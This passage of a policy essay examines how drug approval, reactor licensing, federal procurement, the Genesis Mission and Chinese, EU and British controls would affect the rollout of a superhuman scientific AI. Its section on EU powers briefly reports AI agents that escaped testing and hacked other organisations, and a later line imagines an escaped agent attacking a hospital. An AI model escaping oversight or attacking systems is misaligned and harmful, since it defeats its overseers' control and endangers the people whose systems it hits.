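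How much safety evidence a drug needs depends on how ill its patients are. The FDA extended Hernexeos to new lung cancer patients based on an early-stage study because their illness was so deadly. Its maker must still confirm the benefit in a later study. Drugs that receive this kind of accelerated approval finish clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. That saves more time than any voucher could, although these drugs may differ from others in ways that also speed up their development. A pill that millions of healthy people would take to prevent heart disease is unlikely to get accelerated approval.

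Amodei's estimate of about a year from start to finish is therefore plausible only for an unusually effective drug whose benefit shows within months and whose patients would accept a lot of risk. A psoriasis drug shows results in 16 weeks, but psoriasis rarely kills, so regulators want long safety studies. Pulmonary fibrosis kills, but rentosertib's main result takes a year to measure. For slower diseases, somebody would first have to run at least one long trial to prove that the early biomarkers Amodei hopes for predict the outcome. Later drugs for the same disease could then use them.

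## Reactor licensing and government purchasing

A new reactor design needs an environmental review and a grid connection as well as a safety review, and the first plant of its kind usually needs public money.

### One design, from application to cancellation

NuScale Power's small modular reactor is the best-documented recent American case. Each reactor would produce 50 megawatts, and a power station could hold up to 12. By July 2012 the company was talking to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, about where its design departed from the usual rules. NuScale applied for certification on 31 December 2016. A utility that orders a certified design still needs its own licence to build and run the plant, but the NRC doesn't re-examine the whole design.

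NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million working hours preparing the information for its application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. Those hours equal about a year of work by 1,000 people. The application was more than 12,000 pages long, with another 2 million pages of supporting material, Global Construction Review reports.

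The table compares NuScale's application with a more recent one from TerraPower, a company chaired by Bill Gates that is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming.

| Step | NuScale's first design | TerraPower's Wyoming plant |
|---|---|---|
| Company files | December 2016 | March 2024 |
| NRC accepts the application | March 2017 | May 2024 |
| Staff finish the safety review | August 2020 | December 2025 |
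| Final decision | January 2023 | March 2026 |
| Time from filing to decision | 73 months | 24 months |
| What the decision allows | Utilities may use the design in their own applications | TerraPower may build one plant but not yet run it |

NRC staff finished NuScale's safety review within the 42 months they had planned. Certification took almost 29 months more because a certified design becomes a federal regulation, so the NRC had to draft a rule, invite public comments and get its commissioners to approve the text. Even if an AI had made the safety review instantaneous, NuScale would still have waited about 32 months.

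NuScale caused some of the difficulty itself. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the company applied before it had finished the piping design or tested an important valve in the emergency cooling system. When it tested the valve system, it had to change the design in the middle of the review. Some of the 29 "highly challenging issues" on the staff's list arose because the design or the evidence for it was incomplete. A superhuman scientific AI could probably have prevented many of these problems by completing the calculations before the company filed, but it couldn't have replaced the valve test, because the NRC wants evidence that the hardware works.

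By the time the NRC certified NuScale's 50-megawatt design, the company had moved on to a 77-megawatt version. NuScale applied for approval of the larger design in January 2023, and the NRC granted it in May 2025, about 29 months later and two months ahead of the agency's schedule.

NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities in the western United States, had planned to build a plant at Idaho National Laboratory, with the first unit running by 2029. In January 2023, the month the NRC published its certification, the target price of the plant's electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Too few utilities signed up, and the partners cancelled the project that November. The Department of Energy had paid out about $183 million of a promised $1.36 billion. The department's Office of Inspector General (2026) concluded that it had not managed the project effectively or properly evaluated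 its critical risks.

NuScale's first plant failed because its electricity was too expensive, although nuclear power is the standard example of a valuable technology that rules held back. Regulation contributed to the price, since a company has to recover the cost of a $500 million application from its customers. But faster approval would not have made many more utilities willing to pay $89 per megawatt-hour.

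### The 18-month limit

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months. TerraPower's application was already a year old. The NRC had planned to decide it by August 2026, 27 months after accepting it, but in July 2025 it moved the target up to the end of 2025.

Whether TerraPower's review met the 18-month limit depends on whether the count ends with the safety review or the permit. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* gives 18 months, roughly the time from acceptance to the end of the safety review. The commissioners authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, 22 months after acceptance and 24 after filing. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, the NRC missed its revised target by about three months and beat its original one by five.

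Trump's order doesn't fully explain those five months. TerraPower had spent years in talks with the NRC before filing, and it also attributed the speed to a complete application, its own quick answers, the agency's staff and an earlier act of Congress, NucNet reports. The company must still apply separately for permission to operate the plant. But this was the first commercial reactor the NRC had approved for construction in nearly a decade, and the first ever not cooled by ordinary water. The review of this unfamiliar design took a third as long as that of NuScale's relatively conventional one, although a construction permit settles fewer questions than a certification does.

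AI may speed up applicants more than it speeds up the NRC. In April 2026 the Department of Energy announced that a tool from the company Everstar had drafted one chapter of an NRC licence application as a demonstration, according to a notice on the American Nuclear Society's website. If such tools cut NuScale's 2 million hours to 200,000, many more companies could afford to apply. The NRC would then be overloaded, like the agency in the earlier queue example, and a presidential deadline wouldn't increase the number of engineers it has.

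### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before they permit or pay for them. Projects with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5. The average is higher because a few reviews took more than a decade. A 2023 law set a two-year limit, which agencies can extend. The council later reported a median of a little over two years for statements finished in 2024.

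The NRC finished TerraPower's environmental impact statement in October 2025, about 17 months after accepting the application. The safety review finished later, so the statement probably added nothing to the total licensing time. A slow environmental review does more to delay projects that need no safety licence, such as transmission lines, because nothing else is holding them up.

### What a perfect design would save

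Licensing took about four of the 16 years needed to bring the two newest reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia into service. Their owners applied in March 2008, using a design that Westinghouse had already developed. The NRC issued the licence in February 2012, and the second reactor entered service in April 2024. If construction had still taken as long, both reactors would have been ready after about 13.5 years under an 18-month licensing limit, and after about 12 with an instant licence.

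Delay during construction also makes a reactor more expensive, because the owners pay interest before they have any electricity to sell. If a company spends evenly over n years and borrows at an interest rate of r, the finished plant costs the amount spent multiplied by

(e^(rn) − 1)/(rn)

At 8% interest, a reactor with $10 billion of construction spending costs $12.3 billion if the work takes five years and $16.8 billion if it takes 12. Vogtle's total cost more than doubled during construction, to over $30 billion.

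The value of an AI's reactor design depends on what it improves. A design that was only safer would shorten the NRC's review but not the rest of the schedule. A design that a builder could assemble in three years from parts that ordinary factories can make would save far more time and be much easier to finance. NuScale aimed for something similar, with small units built mostly in factories, and its price still rose by half. Nobody could be sure that an AI's design was cheap to build until somebody had built one, and the first buyer would bear the risk that it wasn't.

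Power plants also need a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the median American project completed in 2023 took about five years from its connection request to the start of operation. Developers can wait for a connection while they apply for a licence and build, so this delay needn't add to the others. A site near an old coal plant, like TerraPower's, may have power lines nearby. TerraPower began non-nuclear construction in June 2024, 21 months before it received its permit, and built during much of the NRC's review.

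### How a federal agency buys something

The government is also a customer for AI systems and what they discover. It buys vaccines, weapons, encryption and a lot of laboratory equipment. To make a purchase, an agency normally gets funding, invites offers, awards a contract and then authorises the product for use on its networks.

Getting funding can be the slowest step. Suppose a federal laboratory decides in December 2026 that it needs an AI system to run its experiments. Agencies will already have sent the White House their fiscal 2028 budget plans that autumn, so unless the laboratory can find spare money, it will have to wait for fiscal 2029, which begins 22 months later, in October 2028. The wait may be longer, because Congress often passes budgets late.

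In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 129 contracts related to weapon systems and found that the time from inviting bids to awarding the contract ranged from less than a month to more than four years. A losing bidder can then protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide, and the agency usually has to stop work on the contract until GAO rules.

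Then a senior official has to accept the security risk of using the product. For cloud software, most agencies rely on FedRAMP, a programme that lets them share one security assessment instead of each doing its own. In March 2025 the programme began FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks, and later gave priority to AI chatbots. That summer the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, said FedRAMP's own review had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. This doesn't count the time a company spends preparing. Vetting for classified networks takes longer still, and Anthropic's took 18 months.

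If the laboratory waits 22 months for its budget, six for an award and 12 for authorisation, it can start using its AI system after 40 months. Cutting authorisation to five weeks would reduce the total to about 29 months, most of it spent waiting for the budget.

A government-wide deal can remove nearly all of the purchasing delay. In August 2025 the GSA negotiated federal prices of $1 for ChatGPT or Claude and 47 cents for Google's Gemini. Agencies hardly needed a budget at these prices, and they didn't have to negotiate their own. These were introductory offers, so the budget problem could return when they expire. Central purchasing also makes it easier to remove a supplier from every agency at once, as Trump tried to do with Anthropic in February 2026.

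These routes suit software that thousands of officials can use in the same form. The laboratory could get a chatbot this way within weeks, but it would probably still need money from Congress and a competition between suppliers to get robots to carry out the experiments.

### Hurrying the national security agencies

Trump tried to speed up purchasing where it is slowest with a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. Other officials had 90 days to plan secure computing facilities for those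 models.

The memorandum blames "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations. An analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) reads the memorandum's promise to close the "capability gap" as a tacit admission that classification and procurement had left the military with worse AI than the public could buy.

The deadlines are for procedures and plans, not for getting new models to analysts. Much of the work depends on money from Congress. Outsiders will find it hard to check the results because part of the guidance is in a classified annex.

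Another part of the memorandum could slow adoption. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable a model they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. These terms are understandable after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But few companies make frontier models, so if the government excludes one or one refuses the terms, agencies have less choice and might get quick access only to the second-best model.

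### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the US government's attempt to build an AI platform for science. Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025) and put the Department of Energy in charge. The platform is supposed to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

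The order set a series of deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it.

| Deadline | Task | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Submit at least 20 scientific challenges to the White House, which then had 30 days to review them | Probably; the department published 26 challenges on 12 February |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify available computing resources | Unclear |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely | Probably not in full |
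| 22 July (240 days) | Review laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments | Unclear |
| 21 August (270 days) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Yes, on a generous reading |
| 24 November (one year) | Report to the president | Unclear; the department published a summary of the year that day |

The doubt about March comes from slides that the Department of Energy (2026) presented three days after the deadline. They described a group of experts as still "devising" the plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. The August entry rests on two events. In June, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a test vehicle called Aires Tide, which it had designed with AI and flown on a "sharply compressed timeline". NNSA (2026) called this the platform's first tangible demonstration. In July, after "several delays and false starts", the department showed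 the platform itself in a prerecorded video at a summit in Washington. Some of the audience were disappointed, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

The mission has moved quickly by government standards. The Department of Energy offered $293 million for research in March, received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks and announced 278 awards in July. It announced the remaining larger awards on 8 October, after its mid-September target. By its first anniversary the mission had 297 projects and a new supercomputer, Lux, which the department had brought online in less than a year, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project, Prometheus, will apply AI to tasks including the design, licensing and construction of nuclear plants. But these are measures of activity, and it is too early to tell whether American science has become more productive.

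Money is the main constraint on the Genesis Mission. Darío Gil, who runs it, said in November that its funding was too small for the effect it should have, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. Both houses of Congress rejected the request, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis. In early December, two months into the fiscal year, Congress still hadn't passed a budget, so the department was running on a temporary extension of the previous year's funding.

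Some of the money may not be new. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, believes the department took the $293 million from its own research offices, renamed it and made those offices compete to get it back. Other agencies have committed over $5 billion, and companies have promised computing power, access to models and other help worth $2.5 billion.

Trump's order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but as a share of the economy, the Senate's figure is less than 0.5% of that project's peak annual budget. Genesis is better evidence that the state can become a large user of private companies' AI than that it is about to replace those companies.

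### Access and use

The video at the July summit promised that scientists could pick a leading model, generate a key and start work with "no waiting on procurement". This seems realistic for software, because the government can negotiate centrally, as it did for chatbots, and let each user skip the four steps.

The laboratories' own preparations are taking longer. People who worked on the platform spent months on a single login for every laboratory and company. They described this as both an administrative and a technical problem. Teams have prepared hundreds of datasets for AI, but Gil says that a "huge amount of effort" remains, because data that anyone can download may still be useless for training a model. Many scientific instruments also need upgrading. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory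 in February of a "massive" gap between the computing power researchers could use and what the laboratories had.

Agencies have been starting AI projects quickly. GAO found that 11 agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Officials told GAO that they struggled to comply with existing federal policies and to find enough technical staff and money. These counts predate the $1 deals, so the numbers are probably much higher now.

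However, an inventory doesn't show how much an agency's work has changed. An agency lists a chatbot that drafts emails and a system that redesigns its inspections as one use each, and it can list a tool that hardly anyone opens. A better measure would be how long an agency takes to do its job. The NRC's review of TerraPower was encouragingly fast, but the known reasons are early talks, a complete application and a shorter hearing process, and AI isn't among them.

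Agencies' use of older technology gives some idea of how slowly they change their routines. In 2022, NRC staff's list of best practices from the NuScale review included using Microsoft's SharePoint so that engineers, lawyers and managers could edit the same draft at the same time. Businesses had been able to buy such software for more than a decade. The government also spends about 80% of its technology budget on running and maintaining existing systems, which leaves little for rebuilding them around AI.

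A national laboratory could therefore have a superhuman scientific AI within weeks of its release, if the developer and the security officials agreed. Connecting the system to the laboratory's instruments and data would take much longer, and getting money from Congress to build what it recommended would take longer still.

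## What China and Europe do, and how rivalry affects control

China makes companies register AI services before the public can use them, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to order a model withdrawn from its market. Both have more formal powers over AI models than the United States does, but neither wrote its rules for a system whose main strength is science.

### China's controls

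China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Providers must assess the security of any public service that could influence public opinion, as nearly any chatbot could, and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers should write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to violations of "core socialist values". The model should answer at least 90% of a random sample acceptably. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, so registration hasn't kept many companies out.

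These rules would do little to contain a superhuman scientific AI. The test mostly covers political and social harm, and the measures exempt companies and institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore use its system to design drugs in-house for years without registering it.

Beijing has more power over technology that leaves the country. It publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added algorithms that recommend personalised content, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, Beijing also demanded that Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that started in China, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

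The evidence on China's travel limits is mixed. The published part is a set of State Council rules, in force since 15 September 2026, that allow exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" or break its rules on importing and exporting technology (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that only actual cases will show outsiders how widely officials apply the rules.

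Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, a limit that Beijing had previously placed on nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. In late September it added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval too. The *Financial Times* reported that the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving during the investigation. These reports all rely on unnamed sources, and none shows how many people the limits affect.

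At home, China wants AI used widely and quickly. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it doesn't explain how officials will measure penetration. Science is the first of the plan's six areas. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University links the plan to the travel restrictions, suggesting that China may be protecting what it already has while speeding up work in strategic fields.

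### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose such a risk, and a superhuman scientific AI would almost certainly exceed that threshold.

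So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. It sent its first binding requests for information in late August, some about safety and others about copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies had replied by 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty. In early December people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was reading the answers.

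If the Commission keeps to this schedule, it will open a case about five months after the companies disclosed the hacks in July. The US Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. But the Commission has to give reasons and hear the company before it issues an order, so the order might be harder to overturn. The Commission also lacks some of the means to act quickly. In September it was still building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

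Whether the act covers unreleased models is disputed. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On the official's reading, a company could still run a superhuman scientific AI in-house without triggering the act, as long as the model didn't escape. The act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, although a developer that sold the same model as a chatbot could hardly claim that exemption.

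Britain has a well-funded testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier models. The Labour government promised one in July 2024 but had not introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. Developers let the institute test models before release because they find the results useful, as thezvi points out in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, but they could stop. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or unwind the purchase of a British AI company. This would help them keep a British superhuman scientific AI under British ownership, but it would not help them obtain an American one.

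### How Europe lost access to Mythos

By restricting Mythos, the United States also decided which foreigners could use it to protect themselves. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations in April and then proposed adding about 70 more. The White House objected on security grounds, and some officials also feared that Anthropic would lack the computing power to serve more organisations without hampering the government's own use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

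It is less certain that Washington was refusing Europeans in particular. Thezvi writes that the EU was pressing for access for its key firms, and that Anthropic wanted to agree but the White House said no. The Hindustan Times report doesn't give the nationality of the 70. Whatever the reason, European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences with Mythos in May (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

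The export-control directive of 12 June then cut off foreigners who already had access, including NATO, without notice. Downing Street asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). Accounts differ on whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) says that ENISA had received Mythos at the start of June, but Bloomberg's later reporting suggests that it was still negotiating. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version throughout.

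On 26 June the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Australian agencies, which had gained access to the preview only two weeks before the ban, did not regain it when the ban ended. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, 76 days after the first American organisations regained it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not give to ENISA or, reportedly, to the British institute, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA and Anthropic had argued for months about the terms, so Washington didn't cause the whole delay.

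Approved Americans therefore waited two or three weeks for Mythos 5, and the EU's main cybersecurity body waited about three months. The EU had some defence in the meantime because OpenAI had given it GPT-5.5-Cyber (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). If open-weight models really are only about four months behind, a foreign laboratory shut out for much longer than that could download a comparable model, quite possibly from China.

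Both scientists and security staff lost access. France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned in June that the American "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and the advanced sciences, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). A French mathematician could still read a proof found by an American model, but couldn't ask the model about the next step.

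European researchers disagree about the remedy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for joint European investment in models and chips, following the example of the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't match models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts, tie it to investment in data centres and back it with credible trade threats. Röttger's plan would work sooner, but it depends on contracts with a company surviving an order from its government. They didn't survive one in June, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*.

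### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments published nearly identical texts, but the American version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both expected the next round in November or earlier. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

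The agreement does not limit what either country builds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the warning channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be near the most the two countries can achieve together, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

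Beijing might learn through a working channel that an American agent had escaped and was attacking a Chinese hospital, but it would not learn that way that an American company had built a superhuman scientific AI, the news Chinese planners would most want. The talks are therefore far from the international control of superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman recommend.

### Guarding abroad and hurrying at home

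Rivalry gives a government reasons both to restrict AI and to leave it alone. A government can act on both by keeping its best system from foreigners while rushing it into use at home.

Some of Washington's actions in 2026 fit this closely. In April the White House was discussing how federal agencies could use Mythos even as the Pentagon tried to blacklist its maker, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). In June the directive applied only to foreigners, Americans were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt the best models without delay.

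But fear of hackers explains some of what officials did better than rivalry with China does, since a jailbroken model is dangerous in anyone's hands. Officials kept GPT-5.6 from most Americans for 13 days, which is hard to explain as an attempt to hurry its use at home. They let Fable 5 go back on sale around the world after less than three weeks. The directive also treated Britain no better than China, and a government worried mainly about China would have had little reason to refuse the British government.

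The Chinese evidence is mixed too. China uses exit bans and the Manus order to protect technology and people, while AI Plus promotes the use of AI in factories and laboratories. Yet Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, which anyone in the United States can download. Registration applies to services for the Chinese public, so in this respect China's rules are stricter at home than abroad. Trump has also claimed that Beijing stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants China to develop its own. If so, Beijing accepted somewhat slower AI progress to become less dependent on foreign chips.

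Europe has no leading model to guard, so rivalry has mostly pushed it to seek access to other countries' models and to pay for its own computing centres. A country's behaviour may depend largely on whether it is ahead. Chinese developers gain customers and influence by giving away their models' weights while they trail the American leaders, and might stop if they took the lead. The best test would come if a Chinese model beat every American one at science. If its developer published the weights and Beijing allowed it, that would be strong evidence against the theory that rivals guard their best systems.

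On this evidence, the leading state would probably restrict foreigners' access to a superhuman scientific AI before it restricted domestic use. Its own agencies would get access first, then approved domestic companies, then allies, and rivals last or never. The state would be more likely to limit domestic use if officials feared what their own citizens might do with the system.

### Competition to start trials

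Countries also compete to host trials of new drugs, and this rivalry has shortened some delays. The table compares what a company needs before it first gives a drug to people.

| Country | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA can object; an ethics board must agree | 30 days for the FDA |
| China, standard route | The drug regulator; silence counts as consent | 60 working days, about 12 weeks |
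| China, fast route for some innovative drugs | The same | 30 working days, about 6 weeks |
| Australia, usual route | A research ethics committee; the company then notifies the regulator | About 4 to 8 weeks in all |

The FDA has the shortest official review limit, so review time alone can't explain why companies run trials elsewhere. Much of the difference lies in the work before and after review. In Australia, a company can usually start a trial without assembling the full dossier the FDA requires, and the government refunds 43.5% of a small company's eligible research spending. A firm that spends A$4 million on a first trial could get A$1.74 million back. China offers lower costs, large hospitals and many patients who have not yet had other treatments.

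Companies based in China started 28% of the world's drug trials in 2023, up from 3% a decade earlier, according to the data company IQVIA. Most of the growth came from Chinese firms testing their own drugs rather than from trials moving to China from elsewhere. Western companies increasingly buy the rights to these drugs. By industry analysts' counts, about three in ten of the molecules that large drugmakers licensed in 2024 came from China.

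China's record is also the best evidence that a regulator can reduce a growing backlog. In 2015 its drug agency had about 22,000 applications waiting. It hired hundreds of reviewers and told companies to check their own trial data or face penalties. The companies then withdrew most of the applications they had been told to check. By the end of 2017 the backlog was about 4,000. China added the fast route shown in the table in 2025. So a government that wants a drug industry can make its reviews much faster in a few years, although part of China's improvement came from removing applications that should never have been submitted.

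Other governments have noticed and want their own trials to start faster. Britain promised in 2025 to cut the time needed to set up a commercial trial from about 250 days to 150, and the American plans of 2026 aim to ease first trials in people.

Competition between countries does less to speed up the later stages of drug development. If starting trials in Australia saves six months, a drug that would have taken 16 years from target to approval arrives about 3% sooner. Regulators can also reject foreign evidence. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug that Eli Lilly had licensed from a Chinese company, because the main trial was run only in China. Rentosertib's final trial is also entirely in China, so the drug might reach Chinese patients years before American ones.
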